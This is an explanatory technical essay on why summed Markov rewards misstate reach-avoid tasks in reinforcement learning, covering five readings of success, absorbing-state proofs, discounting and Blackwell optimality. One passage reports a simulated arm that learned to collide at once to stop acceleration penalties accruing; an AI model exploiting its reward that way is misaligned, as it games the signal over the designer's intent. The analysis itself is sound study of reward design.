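# Why Additive Markov Rewards Misrepresent Reach-Avoid Tasks

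## Reach-avoid tasks and the rewards used to teach them

A reach-avoid task requires an agent to reach a target without first entering a forbidden region. Examples include a delivery robot crossing a room full of furniture and a robot arm moving its gripper to a cube behind a pillar. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) lists work outside robotics on detecting conflicts between aircraft in uncertain wind and on evacuating a building while a hazard spreads.

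In reinforcement learning, a program learns such a task by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the sum of these rewards. The designer therefore has to express "get there and don't crash" as rewards, usually a bonus for arrival, a penalty for collision and a small penalty for every step. Whether the behaviour that maximises the sum is what the designer wanted depends on what the designer meant by the task, and researchers have meant at least five different things by it.

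### A robot in a room

A wheeled robot starts at one door of a room and has to reach a charging mat by the other. Tables stand in the way, the floor is slippery in places, and a person sometimes walks through. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in some state s, which includes everything that affects what can happen next, such as the robot's position and speed and the person's position. The robot takes an action a, say driving forward 25 cm, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). On a slippery patch, the same action can leave the robot in different places, and these probabilities describe how often each occurs. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

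A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it may use the whole history of the run and choose at random. A stationary policy uses the same choice rule whenever the robot is in the same state, whether it got there at step 5 or step 500. Most applications consider only stationary policies without randomness, as *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) notes.

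After each step the robot receives a Markov reward, a number r(s, a, s′) that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly discounted:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which is at most 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight when γ = 0.99 and less than 5% when γ = 0.97. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. Under this interpretation, a robot trained with γ = 0.97 behaves as though the run had a 3% chance of ending at each step.

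The value of a state is the expected return from that state on. When the return is a discounted sum of rewards, this value equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, makes sums practical because a learning program can use it to correct its estimates after every step instead of waiting for the end of the run.

Each run of the task, called an episode, also has to end. Modellers handle this with an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives no reward after entry. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) treats the goal as such a state. Entering an absorbing state has the same effect on the return as ending the episode.

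### What counts as success

The target set contains the states that the robot should reach, and the failure set contains the states it should avoid, such as contact with a table. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define success through the first step T at which the robot is in the target set. The reach-avoid event occurs if

T is finite, and none of the states at steps 0, 1, …, T lies in the failure set.

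What happens after T does not affect whether the robot succeeds. A robot that rolls onto the mat at step 40 succeeds even if it backs into a table at step 55, but it fails if it hits the table at step 20, before reaching the mat. The reach-avoid probability of a policy is the probability that a robot following it succeeds.

The robot fails a reach-avoid task if it collides before reaching the goal or never gets there. For example, a robot that parks behind a table and never moves again is safe, but its reach-avoid probability is zero.

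Because of the order condition, a designer cannot solve the "reach" and "avoid" halves separately and then combine the answers. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons. First, from some states the robot can reach the target and can also stay safe forever, but no single course of action does both. For example, a robot might be able to stay safe by sitting still, but only reach the mat by driving through a glass partition. Second, from other states the robot cannot stay safe forever but can still succeed, as when it is sliding down a ramp towards a stairwell and will cross the mat first. The second case is useful for stating preconditions, such as Hsu and colleagues' example of a car that must not enter an intersection before it reaches a point where crossing traffic can see it.

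The order condition also means that whether an arrival counts depends on earlier events, which a Markov reward cannot depend on. One solution is to make the failure set absorbing, so that a robot that has collided can no longer arrive. The other is to record past collisions in a yes-or-no state variable, as *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) does. Omidi and colleagues point out that whether this variable is needed depends on whether the controller may continue after a collision or must stop.

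### Five readings of the task

The reach-avoid event determines whether a single run succeeded, but not which policy is best. Suppose a collision ends the run and the robot has five possible policies, with the following invented figures.

| Behaviour | Arrives safely | Collides | Never arrives | Steps in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap between two tables | 95% | 5% | 0% | 20 |
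| Along the wall, briskly | 97% | 3% | 0% | 35 |
| Along the wall, slowly | 97% | 3% | 0% | 45 |
| Along the wall, stopping for good if anyone comes near | 90% | 0% | 10% | 60 |
| Staying at the door | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |

Reading 1, guaranteed success under known dynamics, comes from control theory. Hsu and colleagues assume deterministic equations of motion. The reach-avoid set is the set of starting states from which some sequence of controls brings about the reach-avoid event. They compute it with a max-min objective, which scores a run by its best and worst moments instead of by a sum. Under this reading, all policies that succeed are equally good. No behaviour in the table qualifies, since each carries some risk of failure. Without the slippery floor and the passer-by, each route would work either every time or never.

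When outcomes are random, often no policy is certain to succeed, and the obvious substitute is to maximise the reach-avoid probability (reading 2). Kariotoglou and colleagues look for the policy that maximises the probability of entering the target set within a fixed number of steps while staying in a safe set until then. They write this probability as the expected value of a sum of products, one for each time j. Each product has a factor for every step before j, which is 1 if the robot was safe and had not yet reached the target, and 0 otherwise. Its last factor is 1 if the robot is in the target set at time j, and 0 otherwise. A single unsafe step therefore makes every later product zero. They contrast this form with the additive costs that are standard in the field, although a suitable sum of rewards can express this reading exactly, if the target and unsafe sets are both absorbing. In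 the table, the slow and brisk wall routes tie at 97% because this reading does not take speed into account.

Omidi and colleagues study reading 3, the highest reach-avoid probability within a collision limit:

maximise P(target before failure), subject to P(ever entering the failure set) ≤ 1 − δ

Here δ is the safety level the designer demands, and 1 − δ is the collision limit. A limit of 1% rules out the three fastest routes. If the robot can't choose between behaviours at random, its best remaining option is to stop for good whenever someone comes near, even though it then arrives less often than it would on any of the excluded routes. The limit changes the choice only because a robot can fail without colliding. If every run ended either on the mat or in a collision, the probabilities of arrival and collision would add up to 1, so the policy most likely to arrive would also be the least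 likely to collide. The limit would then either permit that policy or rule out every policy.

Neither of these two readings gives any credit for speed. Reading 4, safest first, then fastest, does so in the most cautious way available. Kolobov and colleagues motivate it with an ascent of Mount Everest. Climbers value their lives above any finite cost, so the plan should maximise the probability of reaching the summit before taking cost into account. Formally, this reading ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and breaks ties by their expected cost over the runs that reach it. This is a lexicographic preference, named after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter, then their second. "Safest" here means least likely to fail in any way, including getting stuck, and the brisk wall route ranks first in the table.

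Kolobov and colleagues compare the Everest climber with a traveller who has an expensive concert ticket. The traveller can hire a business jet or take a much cheaper airline connection that might arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper connection is the rational choice. Much of the difficulty with summed rewards arises because designers have preferences like the climber's but write rewards that express the traveller's.

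Reading 5 minimises cost among policies that reach the goal and avoid failure, so success is a constraint and cost is the objective. For systems without randomness, So and colleagues minimise the total cost up to arrival, requiring that the agent arrives without entering a failure state. The cost can be time, but their examples mostly concern energy, such as a quadrotor that saves its battery by exploiting wind patterns. Pan and colleagues extend the idea to random dynamics. They minimise expected cost among policies whose reach-avoid probability is at least p, a threshold the designer picks. From states where no policy can meet the threshold, their formulation improves the probability instead. With p at 95% and time as the cost, the right behaviour is to go through the gap between the tables, because that route meets the threshold and reading 5 does not reward safety beyond it.

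### The summed reward

Write B for the goal bonus, C for the collision penalty and c for the step cost, all as positive amounts. In its plain form the summed reward for one step is

r(s, a, s′) = B·[s′ is in the target set] − C·[s′ is in the failure set] − c

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. Both sets are absorbing, so the robot collects B or pays C at most once. Without discounting (γ = 1), the expected return of a policy is

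B × P(target first) − C × P(failure first) − c × (expected number of steps).

When γ is below 1, a bonus or penalty received at step N is multiplied by γ^(N−1), so discounting reduces both the bonus for a late arrival and the penalty for a late collision.

The weights thus put arrival, collision and time, which the readings keep separate, on one scale and set how much of one offsets another. Pan and colleagues report that most safe reinforcement learning methods put the "reach" part of the task into the reward this way, either as a single reward at the goal or through extra terms that reward progress. So and colleagues describe the weighted sum as the common approach when cost also matters, and warn that the best policy for the sum need not be the best policy for the original problem.

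The weights vary widely in recent navigation work. In *RVN-Bench*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) train indoor robots with a reward of 1.0 for reaching a goal and −0.1 for a collision, which ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.01, adjusted by the change in distance to the goal. They added the collision term to a reward common in navigation research, and its penalty equals that of ten steps of delay. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) uses a bonus and a penalty of 10 each, plus a term for progress towards the goal.

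*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), a robot-arm paper, is unusually explicit about how its reward trades safety against progress. Each penalty for coming too close to an obstacle equals the reward for moving 2 cm closer to the goal, and the paper states that this balance imposes no hard safety constraint. It also includes a simple form of the memory that the order condition requires. After a contact, an "unsafe" flag stays on, and the arm receives an extra penalty at every later step.

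### Two robot arms

Two other 2026 papers describe their rewards in more detail. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, July 2026) presents a benchmark that trains thousands of simulated arms in parallel on one graphics card. Each arm starts in a random pose and has 125 steps, or five seconds, to bring its tip to a random target with a ball somewhere in its workspace. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, November 2026) uses a simulated arm that has to get past two pillars it cannot sense.

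| | Weihing and Eivazi | Hao |
|---|---|---|
| Goal bonus | 1, times a weight | 5.0, once |
| Collision penalty | none; a collision ends the episode | 0.2 for each step inside a pillar; the episode continues |
| Step cost | none | 0.05 |
| Distance to target | payment that grows as the arm gets closer | minus the distance in metres, plus 1.0 times any reduction in it |
| Nearness to obstacle | penalty for each link of the arm within a set distance | 1.5 times a "potential field" within 8 cm of a pillar; 2.0 times a penalty for rising above the pillars |
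| Jerky movement | penalties tried, then dropped | 0.03 times the squared change in action size |
| Discount factor | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Other end of episode | 125 steps | arrival, or 100 steps |

Weihing and Eivazi print no values for the weights on the bonus, the distance term and the obstacle term. They do explain the shape of the distance term. It pays in proportion to twice the arm's maximum reach minus the current distance to the target, which keeps the reward from going negative in almost all cases. (An alternative version drops the bonus and pays an exponential function of the distance, which falls from 82% of its maximum at 1 cm to 14% at 10 cm. It learned slightly faster on the reach-avoid task but settled on a policy with somewhat more collisions.)

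The sign of the reward matters here because a crash carries no direct penalty. A crash ends the episode, and the arm loses whatever reward it would still have collected, so this deters crashing only when that remaining reward would be positive in total. Weihing and Eivazi saw this in their experiments without an obstacle, where the arm could still collide with itself. When they added a larger penalty on acceleration, the arm learned to collide immediately, which stopped the penalties from accumulating.

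Their measure of success is also stricter than the reach-avoid event. The episode continues after the arm touches the target, and it counts as a failure if the arm then hits the ball. By that measure, their best agents succeeded in 86.8% of episodes on one make of arm and 95.2% on another.

Hao gives reasons for most of the terms. The bonus explicitly rewards arrival and offsets the reward lost on detours around the pillars. The step cost reduces the return from long detours, so the policy has to trade path length against safety. Collisions do not end the episode because, in preliminary runs where they did, the arm trained without the potential field ended up colliding in every episode. Hao fixed the weights once, before the experiments, and does not claim they are the best.

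The potential field is a penalty that starts at zero 8 cm from a pillar and rises with the square of the intrusion to its full value at the surface. It provides most of the deterrent against entering a pillar. The collision penalty for a step inside a pillar is only four times the step cost, and it would take 25 such steps to cancel the bonus. The field adds a further penalty of 1.5 for the same step, more than seven times the collision penalty.

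Hao's arm can also pass through a pillar and still collect the bonus on the other side, so the training signal does not enforce the order condition. The evaluation enforces it through a "safe success rate", which counts only episodes in which the arm arrives without having touched a pillar. Since the episode stops on arrival, these are exactly the episodes in which the reach-avoid event occurs within 100 steps. The plain arrival rate can be much higher than the safe success rate, staying near 100% even for policies that collide in 80% of episodes.

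Neither paper gives an acceptable probability of collision or a required probability of success from which the weights could be derived, yet the weights determine which behaviour scores highest. We can score the five behaviours in the room with the bonus, penalty and step cost of Lee and colleagues, leaving out the progress term and discounting, and assuming that failed runs last as long as successful ones. The gap between the tables then scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.745, and the brisk wall route scores 0.617. The robot therefore goes through the gap, which is right under reading 5 with p at 95% and wrong under readings 2, 3 and 4. If the collision penalty is raised from 0.1 to 10, the brisk wall route scores highest, which suits readings 2 and 4 but breaks a 1% collision limit. For which readings does the summed reward favour the policy the designer wanted, and for which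 can any choice of weights make it do so?

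## When a sum of rewards states the task exactly

For reading 2, the highest reach-avoid probability, a goal bonus of 1 always works, with no step cost, no discount and, perhaps surprisingly, no collision penalty. The short proof depends on what can happen after a collision, and "works" can mean three different things.

### Three standards for a reward

With a bonus of 1, a collision penalty of 2, no step cost and no discount, both wall routes in the room example score 0.97 − 0.03 × 2 = 0.91. The other three behaviours score less, and none has a higher reach-avoid probability. Among these five behaviours, the reward therefore has the right optimum, meaning that any policy that maximises the return also maximises the reach-avoid probability.

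The sum of rewards ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Stopping for good whenever someone comes near scores 0.90, while going through the gap between the tables scores 0.85, even though the gap gets the robot to the mat more often (95% against 90%). This would not matter to a designer who could count on finding the best policy, but training often ends before that, and until then the learning program is comparing imperfect policies.

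If the floor along the wall were slightly more slippery, the wall routes might arrive in 96% of runs and collide in 4%. They would still be the most likely to succeed, but their score would drop to 0.88, and stopping permanently would score higher. The earlier optimum was therefore right only because of the particular numbers used. A reward is portable if it stays right whatever the transition probabilities are.

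Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, build portability into their definition of a translation from tasks to rewards. The translation may use the states, the actions, the starting state and the labels that mark states as, say, target or obstacle. It may not use the transition probabilities, and the policies that are optimal for the reward must be optimal for the task under all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), which translates tasks written in formal logic into average rewards, imposes the same rule because a learning program generally does not know the probabilities. (A designer who did know them could compute the best policy first and then charge 1 for every action that departs from it. That reward would have the right optimum, but by then the designer would have no use for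 it.)

### The proof

Suppose the target set and the failure set are both absorbing and the robot starts outside them. It receives 1 on the step that takes it into the target set and 0 on every other step, with γ = 1. A run can then go three ways. If the robot reaches the target first, it collects 1 on that step and nothing afterwards, so the return is 1. If it collides first, it can never leave the failure set, so it never collects anything. If it does neither, the return is again 0. The return is therefore 1 when the reach-avoid event occurs and 0 when it does not, and

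expected return = 1 × P(target first) + 0 × P(anything else) = reach-avoid probability.

This argument holds for any transition probabilities and any policy, including one that uses the whole history and chooses at random. The reward has the right optimum and ranking, and it is portable. It also covers reading 1, because in an environment without randomness the best return from a state is 1 if some sequence of controls succeeds from there, and 0 otherwise.

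The robot still has a reason to avoid the tables, because a crash forfeits its chance of earning the 1. Crashing reduces its expected reward by 0.9 if it would otherwise have succeeded with probability 0.9, but by only 0.02 if that probability was 0.02. In the second case, the robot will drive at a table if doing so raises its probability of success to 0.03. This behavior is correct under Reading 2, but a designer who has to pay for damaged tables may want a different reading.

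In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) proved a version for continuous states and actions. They show that, under some continuity conditions, a stationary deterministic policy attains the highest probability if every policy reaches either the target set or the set to be avoided in finite time. Their examples include an investor who wants to reach a certain level of wealth without first falling below a minimum.

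Under that proviso a collision penalty makes no difference. If p is the reach-avoid probability and every run ends, the robot collides with probability 1 − p, and the expected return with a penalty C is

p − C × (1 − p) = (1 + C) × p − C.

This increases with p for every C ≥ 0, so a penalty of any size gives the same ranking as no penalty, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out. The condition fails in the room because the robot can stop permanently, which is why a penalty of 2 did harm.

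Adding a constant to every reward is more dangerous. When all runs last equally long, it doesn't change how policies rank. But if arrival has a reward of 1, collision −1 and every other step 0, adding 1 to each makes them 2, 0 and 1, so the robot does best to stay on the floor for as long as it can. Chatterjee and colleagues give a second example, with −1 for arrival, −3 for collision and 0 for every other step, and conclude that the robot would again delay the end. That is right only if it can do so forever, because never finishing scores 0, which is better than the −1 for arriving. If every run has to end, the expected score is 2p − 3, where p is the probability of arrival, and this ranks the policies correctly.

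### What the absorbing states contribute

Now suppose the robot continues after a collision, and nothing in its state records that the collision happened. We compare four runs, without a step cost or discount.

| Run | Summed reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the mat without a collision | B | 1 |
| Collides and never reaches the mat | −C | 0 |
| Collides, then reaches the mat | B − C | 0 |
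| Does neither | 0 | 0 |

The summed rewards of the first two runs add up to B − C, and so do those of the last two. But the success scores add up to 1 for the first two runs and 0 for the last two. No choice of B and C can therefore reproduce the success scores, even after rescaling the scores or adding a constant to each.

More elaborate rewards do not escape this. Suppose every run passes through the same doorway halfway. In the first half the robot either hits a table or doesn't, and in the second half it goes either to the mat or to a corner. Once the robot is through the doorway, a Markov reward cannot depend on what happened before it. The total for a run is then one number for the first half plus another for the second, and exchanging the second halves of two runs leaves their combined total unchanged. This is true of distance terms, potential fields and any other Markov reward. (With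 a discount it also holds, if the first halves take equally long.)

Suppose that in half of all runs, the slippery floor throws the robot into a table before the midpoint. One policy then drives to the mat only if the robot has collided, and another only if it hasn't. The first has a reach-avoid probability of 0 and the second 50%, but every undiscounted Markov reward gives them the same expected return, so none can rank them correctly. A Markov reward can still produce an optimal policy in this environment, because a bonus at the mat makes the robot always go there, which also succeeds half the time.

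That optimum does not carry over to every environment. If C is smaller than B, the robot may have to choose between a route that always smashes through a table before reaching the mat and a clean route that sometimes succeeds and otherwise gets stuck. When the clean route's chance of success is small enough, the first route scores higher, even though it never counts as a success. If C is at least as large as B, the robot may have to choose between standing still and a route that succeeds with probability 40% and otherwise ends in a collision. The route scores 0.4B − 0.6C, which is negative, so the robot stands still and gives up a 40% chance of success. Every pair of weights fails in one of these two environments. Hao's arm trains under these conditions, since it can pass through a pillar and still collect the bonus, although its reward has further terms.

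Ending the episode at the first collision removes the run that collides and then arrives. With C = 0, the remaining runs score B, 0 and 0, which are the success scores multiplied by B. The episode must also end when the robot reaches the target set. Otherwise the robot could roll on and off the mat to collect the bonus repeatedly, and a collision after arrival would count against a run that had already succeeded.

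If the robot has to keep moving after a collision, recording whether it has collided works equally well. The state becomes (s, h), where the bit h changes from 0 to 1 at the first collision. This at most doubles the number of states. The robot receives a reward of 1 for entering the target with h = 0 and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov because h is part of the state. Under reading 2, the robot can ignore h when choosing actions, because nothing it does after a collision affects its success. It still needs h to estimate values, because the same spot next to the mat may have value 0.99 before a collision but has value 0 after one.

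Neither repair requires knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues allow a translation to change the environment as long as a program can simulate the new environment by running the old one as a black box. Here the program only has to check for contact after each step and, if there is contact, end the episode or set the bit.

Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, use the bit for a problem in which behaviour after a collision matters. They maximise the probability of ever reaching the target while limiting the probability of ever entering the failure set, and an arrival after a collision still counts. In their five-state example, the only certain route from state 3 to the target passes through a forbidden state. A run that started in state 3 can take this route at most half the time without exceeding the limit. A run that came to state 3 from another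 forbidden state can always take it, because a further collision doesn't raise the probability of ever having one. A policy that depends only on the current state must treat both runs alike, and does worse. In their simulations, paths steer around the obstacles until they hit one and then no longer avoid them. A designer who cares about the second collision as much as the first therefore needs more than this bit.

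### Products and averages

Control theorists write the same probability as the expected value of a sum of products, in which one unsafe step cancels everything after it. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended earlier work on keeping a system safe to the reach-avoid problem. In symbols, the sum that Kariotoglou and colleagues use for success within N steps is

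Σ (j = 0 to N) g(x₀) · g(x₁) · … · g(xⱼ₋₁) · [xⱼ is in the target set]

where g(x) is 1 if x is safe and outside the target set, and 0 otherwise. Take a run that first reaches the target at step 3 without a collision. The terms for steps 0, 1 and 2 are zero because the robot is not yet in the target set. The term for step 3 is 1. All later terms contain g(x₃), which is 0, so the total is 1.

The objective that Kariotoglou and colleagues contrast with additive costs is closer to them than it looks, because the running product g(x₀) · … · g(xⱼ₋₁) is a single remembered bit. It starts at 1 and drops to 0 permanently after the first visit to either set, and a program can update it from the current state alone. Chatterjee and colleagues convert the objective to a sum by stopping the run at the first entry into either set. While the run lasts, every factor in the products is 1, so dropping the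 factors leaves a sum with a reward of 1 in the target set.

*Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) compares additive and multiplicative costs for a controller that has to keep a system safe using noisy measurements. With additive costs, the controller needs only the probability of each possible state given its measurements so far. Lesser and Oishi derive the extra information that multiplicative costs require, and find that it matches what the additive form gives once the state includes a bit recording whether the system has stayed safe. The additive form therefore keeps the cost function simpler by making the state more complex. For example, a robot with poor touch sensors would have to track how likely it is to have hit something already, together with where it is.

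Both forms lead to the same calculation. Let V(k, x) be the highest achievable probability of success from state x at step k. It is 1 in the target set and 0 in the failure set. For all other states before the last step, it is the expected value of V(k + 1, ·) at the next state under the best action. A program computes V backwards from the last step, where V is 1 in the target set and 0 everywhere else.

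Ávila and Junca's other form uses a long-run average. They alter the transitions so that the system can never leave either set, then give a reward of 1 for every step spent in the target set. A robot that reaches the mat at step 40 has an average reward of 0.6 over the first 100 steps and 0.996 over the first 10,000, and the average tends to 1. A robot that never arrives, or collides first, has an average of 0. The mean of the long-run average over all runs is again the reach-avoid probability.

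Omidi and colleagues prove this for every policy, including those that use the whole history. Since the robot cannot leave the target set, the probability of being there at step k equals the probability of having arrived by step k. As k grows, this probability converges to the probability of ever arriving, so its average over the steps converges to the same limit. The robot cannot leave the failure set either, so it cannot have collided before arriving. A second average, with a reward of 1 for every step outside the failure set, gives the probability of never colliding. Omidi and colleagues use it to impose the collision limit of reading 3.

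The average form handles stalled runs. It also implies that, with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for reading 2, even when the robot can stop for good. If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds such a policy. Ávila and Junca tried this on a 100 × 50 grid with obstacles, where a wind pushes an object off course. All 500 simulated paths from one starting point reached the target. From another, where the computed probability was low, most drifted away.

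### Why designers use other rewards anyway

An exact reward is of little use if the robot cannot learn from it. Until the robot first reaches the mat, every run returns 0, whether it crashed at once or missed the mat by a centimetre. If random driving reaches the mat once in 10,000 runs, the robot will probably learn nothing about which actions are better from its first several thousand runs. The distance terms in the rewards of Hao and of Weihing and Eivazi give the arm feedback from the first step.

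Learning without a discount is also harder to guarantee. Suppose the robot stands between two tables and can either drive or wait. If it drives, it reaches the mat with probability 90%, hits a table with probability 5% and slips back to the same spot with probability 5%. Waiting leaves it where it is. The Bellman equation for the value V of this spot is

V = the larger of 0.9 + 0.05 × V and V.

The true value is 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947, but 0.96 and 1 also satisfy the equation because waiting appears to preserve whatever value is estimated. A program that applies the equation repeatedly from an estimate of 0 gets 0.9, then 0.945, then 0.947. If it starts from 1 instead, the estimate stays at 1 and the robot waits for ever. The true value is the smallest solution, and Chatterjee and colleagues likewise identify the best reach-avoid probability as the smallest non-negative solution of their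 equation.

A discount removes the false solutions. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth only 0.99 × V, so an estimate that starts at 1 shrinks by 1% per update, and after six updates driving has the higher estimated value. Such an update is called a contraction because it multiplies the largest error by at most γ, but at γ = 1 the error need not shrink.

Even the correct values do not determine what the robot should do, since driving and waiting look equally good at V = 0.947. Chatterjee and colleagues show that under an optimal policy, each action must preserve the best attainable probability, and the value remaining in unfinished runs must shrink to zero. Waiting forever meets only the first condition.

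The guarantee requires discounting, which reduces accuracy. Omidi and colleagues measured this loss on a simulated inverted pendulum with a different objective. They computed the set of states from which a controller can keep the pendulum within its limits with certainty, and compared it with a discounted method's approximations. The closest match came at γ = 1, where the guarantee does not apply. At γ ≈ 0.97, the method marked a visibly larger region as safe, including states from which every policy has some chance of failing.

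Alur and colleagues prove a further obstacle, concerning how much experience a learning program needs. For discounted sums, there are algorithms that, with high probability, output a clearly suboptimal policy only a limited number of times. The limit depends on the number of states and actions and on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the transition probabilities. No such algorithm exists for the probability of reaching a target, even if there is nothing to avoid. Suppose a robot can push a gate as often as it likes without penalty. If each push has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the gate, the robot will eventually get through with probability one. If the gate never opens, that probability is zero. Telling the two cases apart takes roughly a million pushes, and if the chance per push were a thousand times smaller, it would take a thousand times as many, even though the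 number of states would be the same. Under a discounted sum with γ = 0.99, the one-in-a-million gate is worth only about 0.0001, so a program that ignores it loses almost nothing.

Finally, the exact reward, like reading 2, does not depend on how quickly the robot arrives, so the robot between the tables could wait a thousand steps before driving and lose nothing. A time limit, such as the 100 or 125 steps of the two robot arms, only partly helps. The sum then equals the probability of arriving within the limit, which is what Kariotoglou and colleagues maximise. But the best action now depends on how many steps are left, so the state has to include a clock, and any arrival before the limit still counts the same. Designers who want the robot to hurry therefore add a discount or a penalty for each step, and with either one the robot can gain by accepting a lower chance of arriving to arrive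 sooner.

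## Why the agent accepts collision risk to arrive sooner

Suppose the robot can reach the mat by two routes. The short route takes n steps and ends in a narrow gap, where the robot hits a table with probability p and otherwise rolls onto the mat. The safe route takes m more steps and always succeeds. Under reading 2 (highest reach-avoid probability) and reading 4 (safest first, then fastest), the robot should take the safe route, however long the detour and however small p is. A robot that maximises a summed reward will often take the short route.

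### The break-even point

With a discount and no step cost, the robot collects the bonus or pays the penalty on its last step, so the expected returns are

short route: γ^(n−1) × [(1 − p)B − pC]

safe route: γ^(n+m−1) × B.

Dividing both by γ^(n−1) × B leaves 1 − p − p × C/B for the short route and γ^m for the safe one. The robot therefore takes the short route exactly when

C/B < (1 − γ^m)/p − 1.

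The length of the short route cancels out because any collision happens on the step when the robot would have arrived. With γ = 0.99 and a detour of 10 steps, γ^m is about 0.904, so the detour reduces the discounted bonus by 9.6%. If p = 0.01, the robot goes through the gap unless the collision penalty is more than about 8.6 times the goal bonus. If p = 0.001, this threshold rises to about 95 because the robot incurs the penalty less often.

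Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. Under that interpretation, taking ten extra steps carries a 9.6% chance of losing the bonus, while going through the gap carries only a 1% chance. Going through the gap would be sensible if the run really could end at any moment.

A step cost without a discount leads to nearly the same result. The short route returns (1 − p)B − pC − nc and the safe route returns B − (n + m)c. The detour costs mc and saves p(B + C) on average, so the robot takes the short route exactly when

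C/B < mc/(pB) − 1.

With c = 0.01, B = 1, m = 10 and p = 0.01, the threshold is 9. Many rewards, including Hao's, combine a discount with a step cost, which makes the short route more attractive than either would alone.

### Collisions per thousand trips

The robot has made no mistake in these calculations. The designer asked for the largest sum, and the short route has it. Once time has a price and a collision has a finite price, the two prices fix an exchange rate between them. Solving the conditions above for p gives the highest collision probability the robot will accept to save m steps:

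(1 − γ^m)/(1 + C/B) with a discount, and mc/(B + C) with a step cost.

For a saving of ten steps per trip, this gives the following rates.

| Collision penalty ÷ goal bonus | Collisions accepted per 1,000 trips, γ = 0.99 | Collisions accepted per 1,000 trips, step cost of 1% of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 100 |
| 1 | 48 | 50 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.10 |

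No finite collision penalty reduces the accepted risk to zero. Discounting and step costs have different effects when the detour is long, however. Discounting can remove at most the whole bonus B, so the accepted risk never exceeds B/(B + C), which is 50% when the penalty C equals the bonus. A step cost sets no such limit, and once the detour's added step cost mc exceeds B + C, the robot prefers a certain collision to the detour.

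With some published reward weights, an agent would accept a large increase in risk to save a few steps. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in it. The agent gets 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a hole and −1 for each step. Without a discount, saving one step offsets a five-percentage-point increase in the risk of falling. The indoor robots of Lee and colleagues get 1 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. Ignoring their progress term and any discount, they would accept about 91 more collisions per thousand trips to save ten steps per trip.

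A large penalty can also mislead a designer who compares it with the wrong quantity. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot with rewards of 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash, and states that these values make safety clearly dominate. They do dominate the small movement rewards, which the paper compares them with, but the crash penalty is only as large as the goal bonus. At γ = 0.99, and without the movement terms, this robot would accept 48 crashes per thousand trips to save ten steps.

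### A discount factor close enough to 1

A designer could also leave out the collision penalty and raise the discount factor γ. With C = 0 and no step cost, the safe route has the higher expected return when γ^m > 1 − p. For m = 10 and p = 0.01, this requires γ^10 > 0.99, or γ above about 0.999.

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1, now known as a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) summarises a proof. The values of a fixed stationary policy solve a set of linear equations, one Bellman equation per state. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values in the same state. Unless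 that difference is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. There are also only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their ranking in each state stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into a finite number of intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy. The two-route example has two intervals, with the short route optimal below about 0.999 and the safe route optimal above it.

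The policy in the last segment is a good one for a reach-avoid task. If the only reward is a bonus of 1 at the target, and T is the step on which the robot arrives, then for γ close to 1 the expected return is approximately

P(success) − (1 − γ) × E[(T − 1) × 1{success}],

where 1{success} is 1 in successful runs and 0 in all others. As γ approaches 1, the second term becomes too small to outweigh any difference in the probability of success, but it still breaks ties in favour of faster arrival. The Blackwell-optimal policy therefore satisfies reading 4 as well as reading 2.

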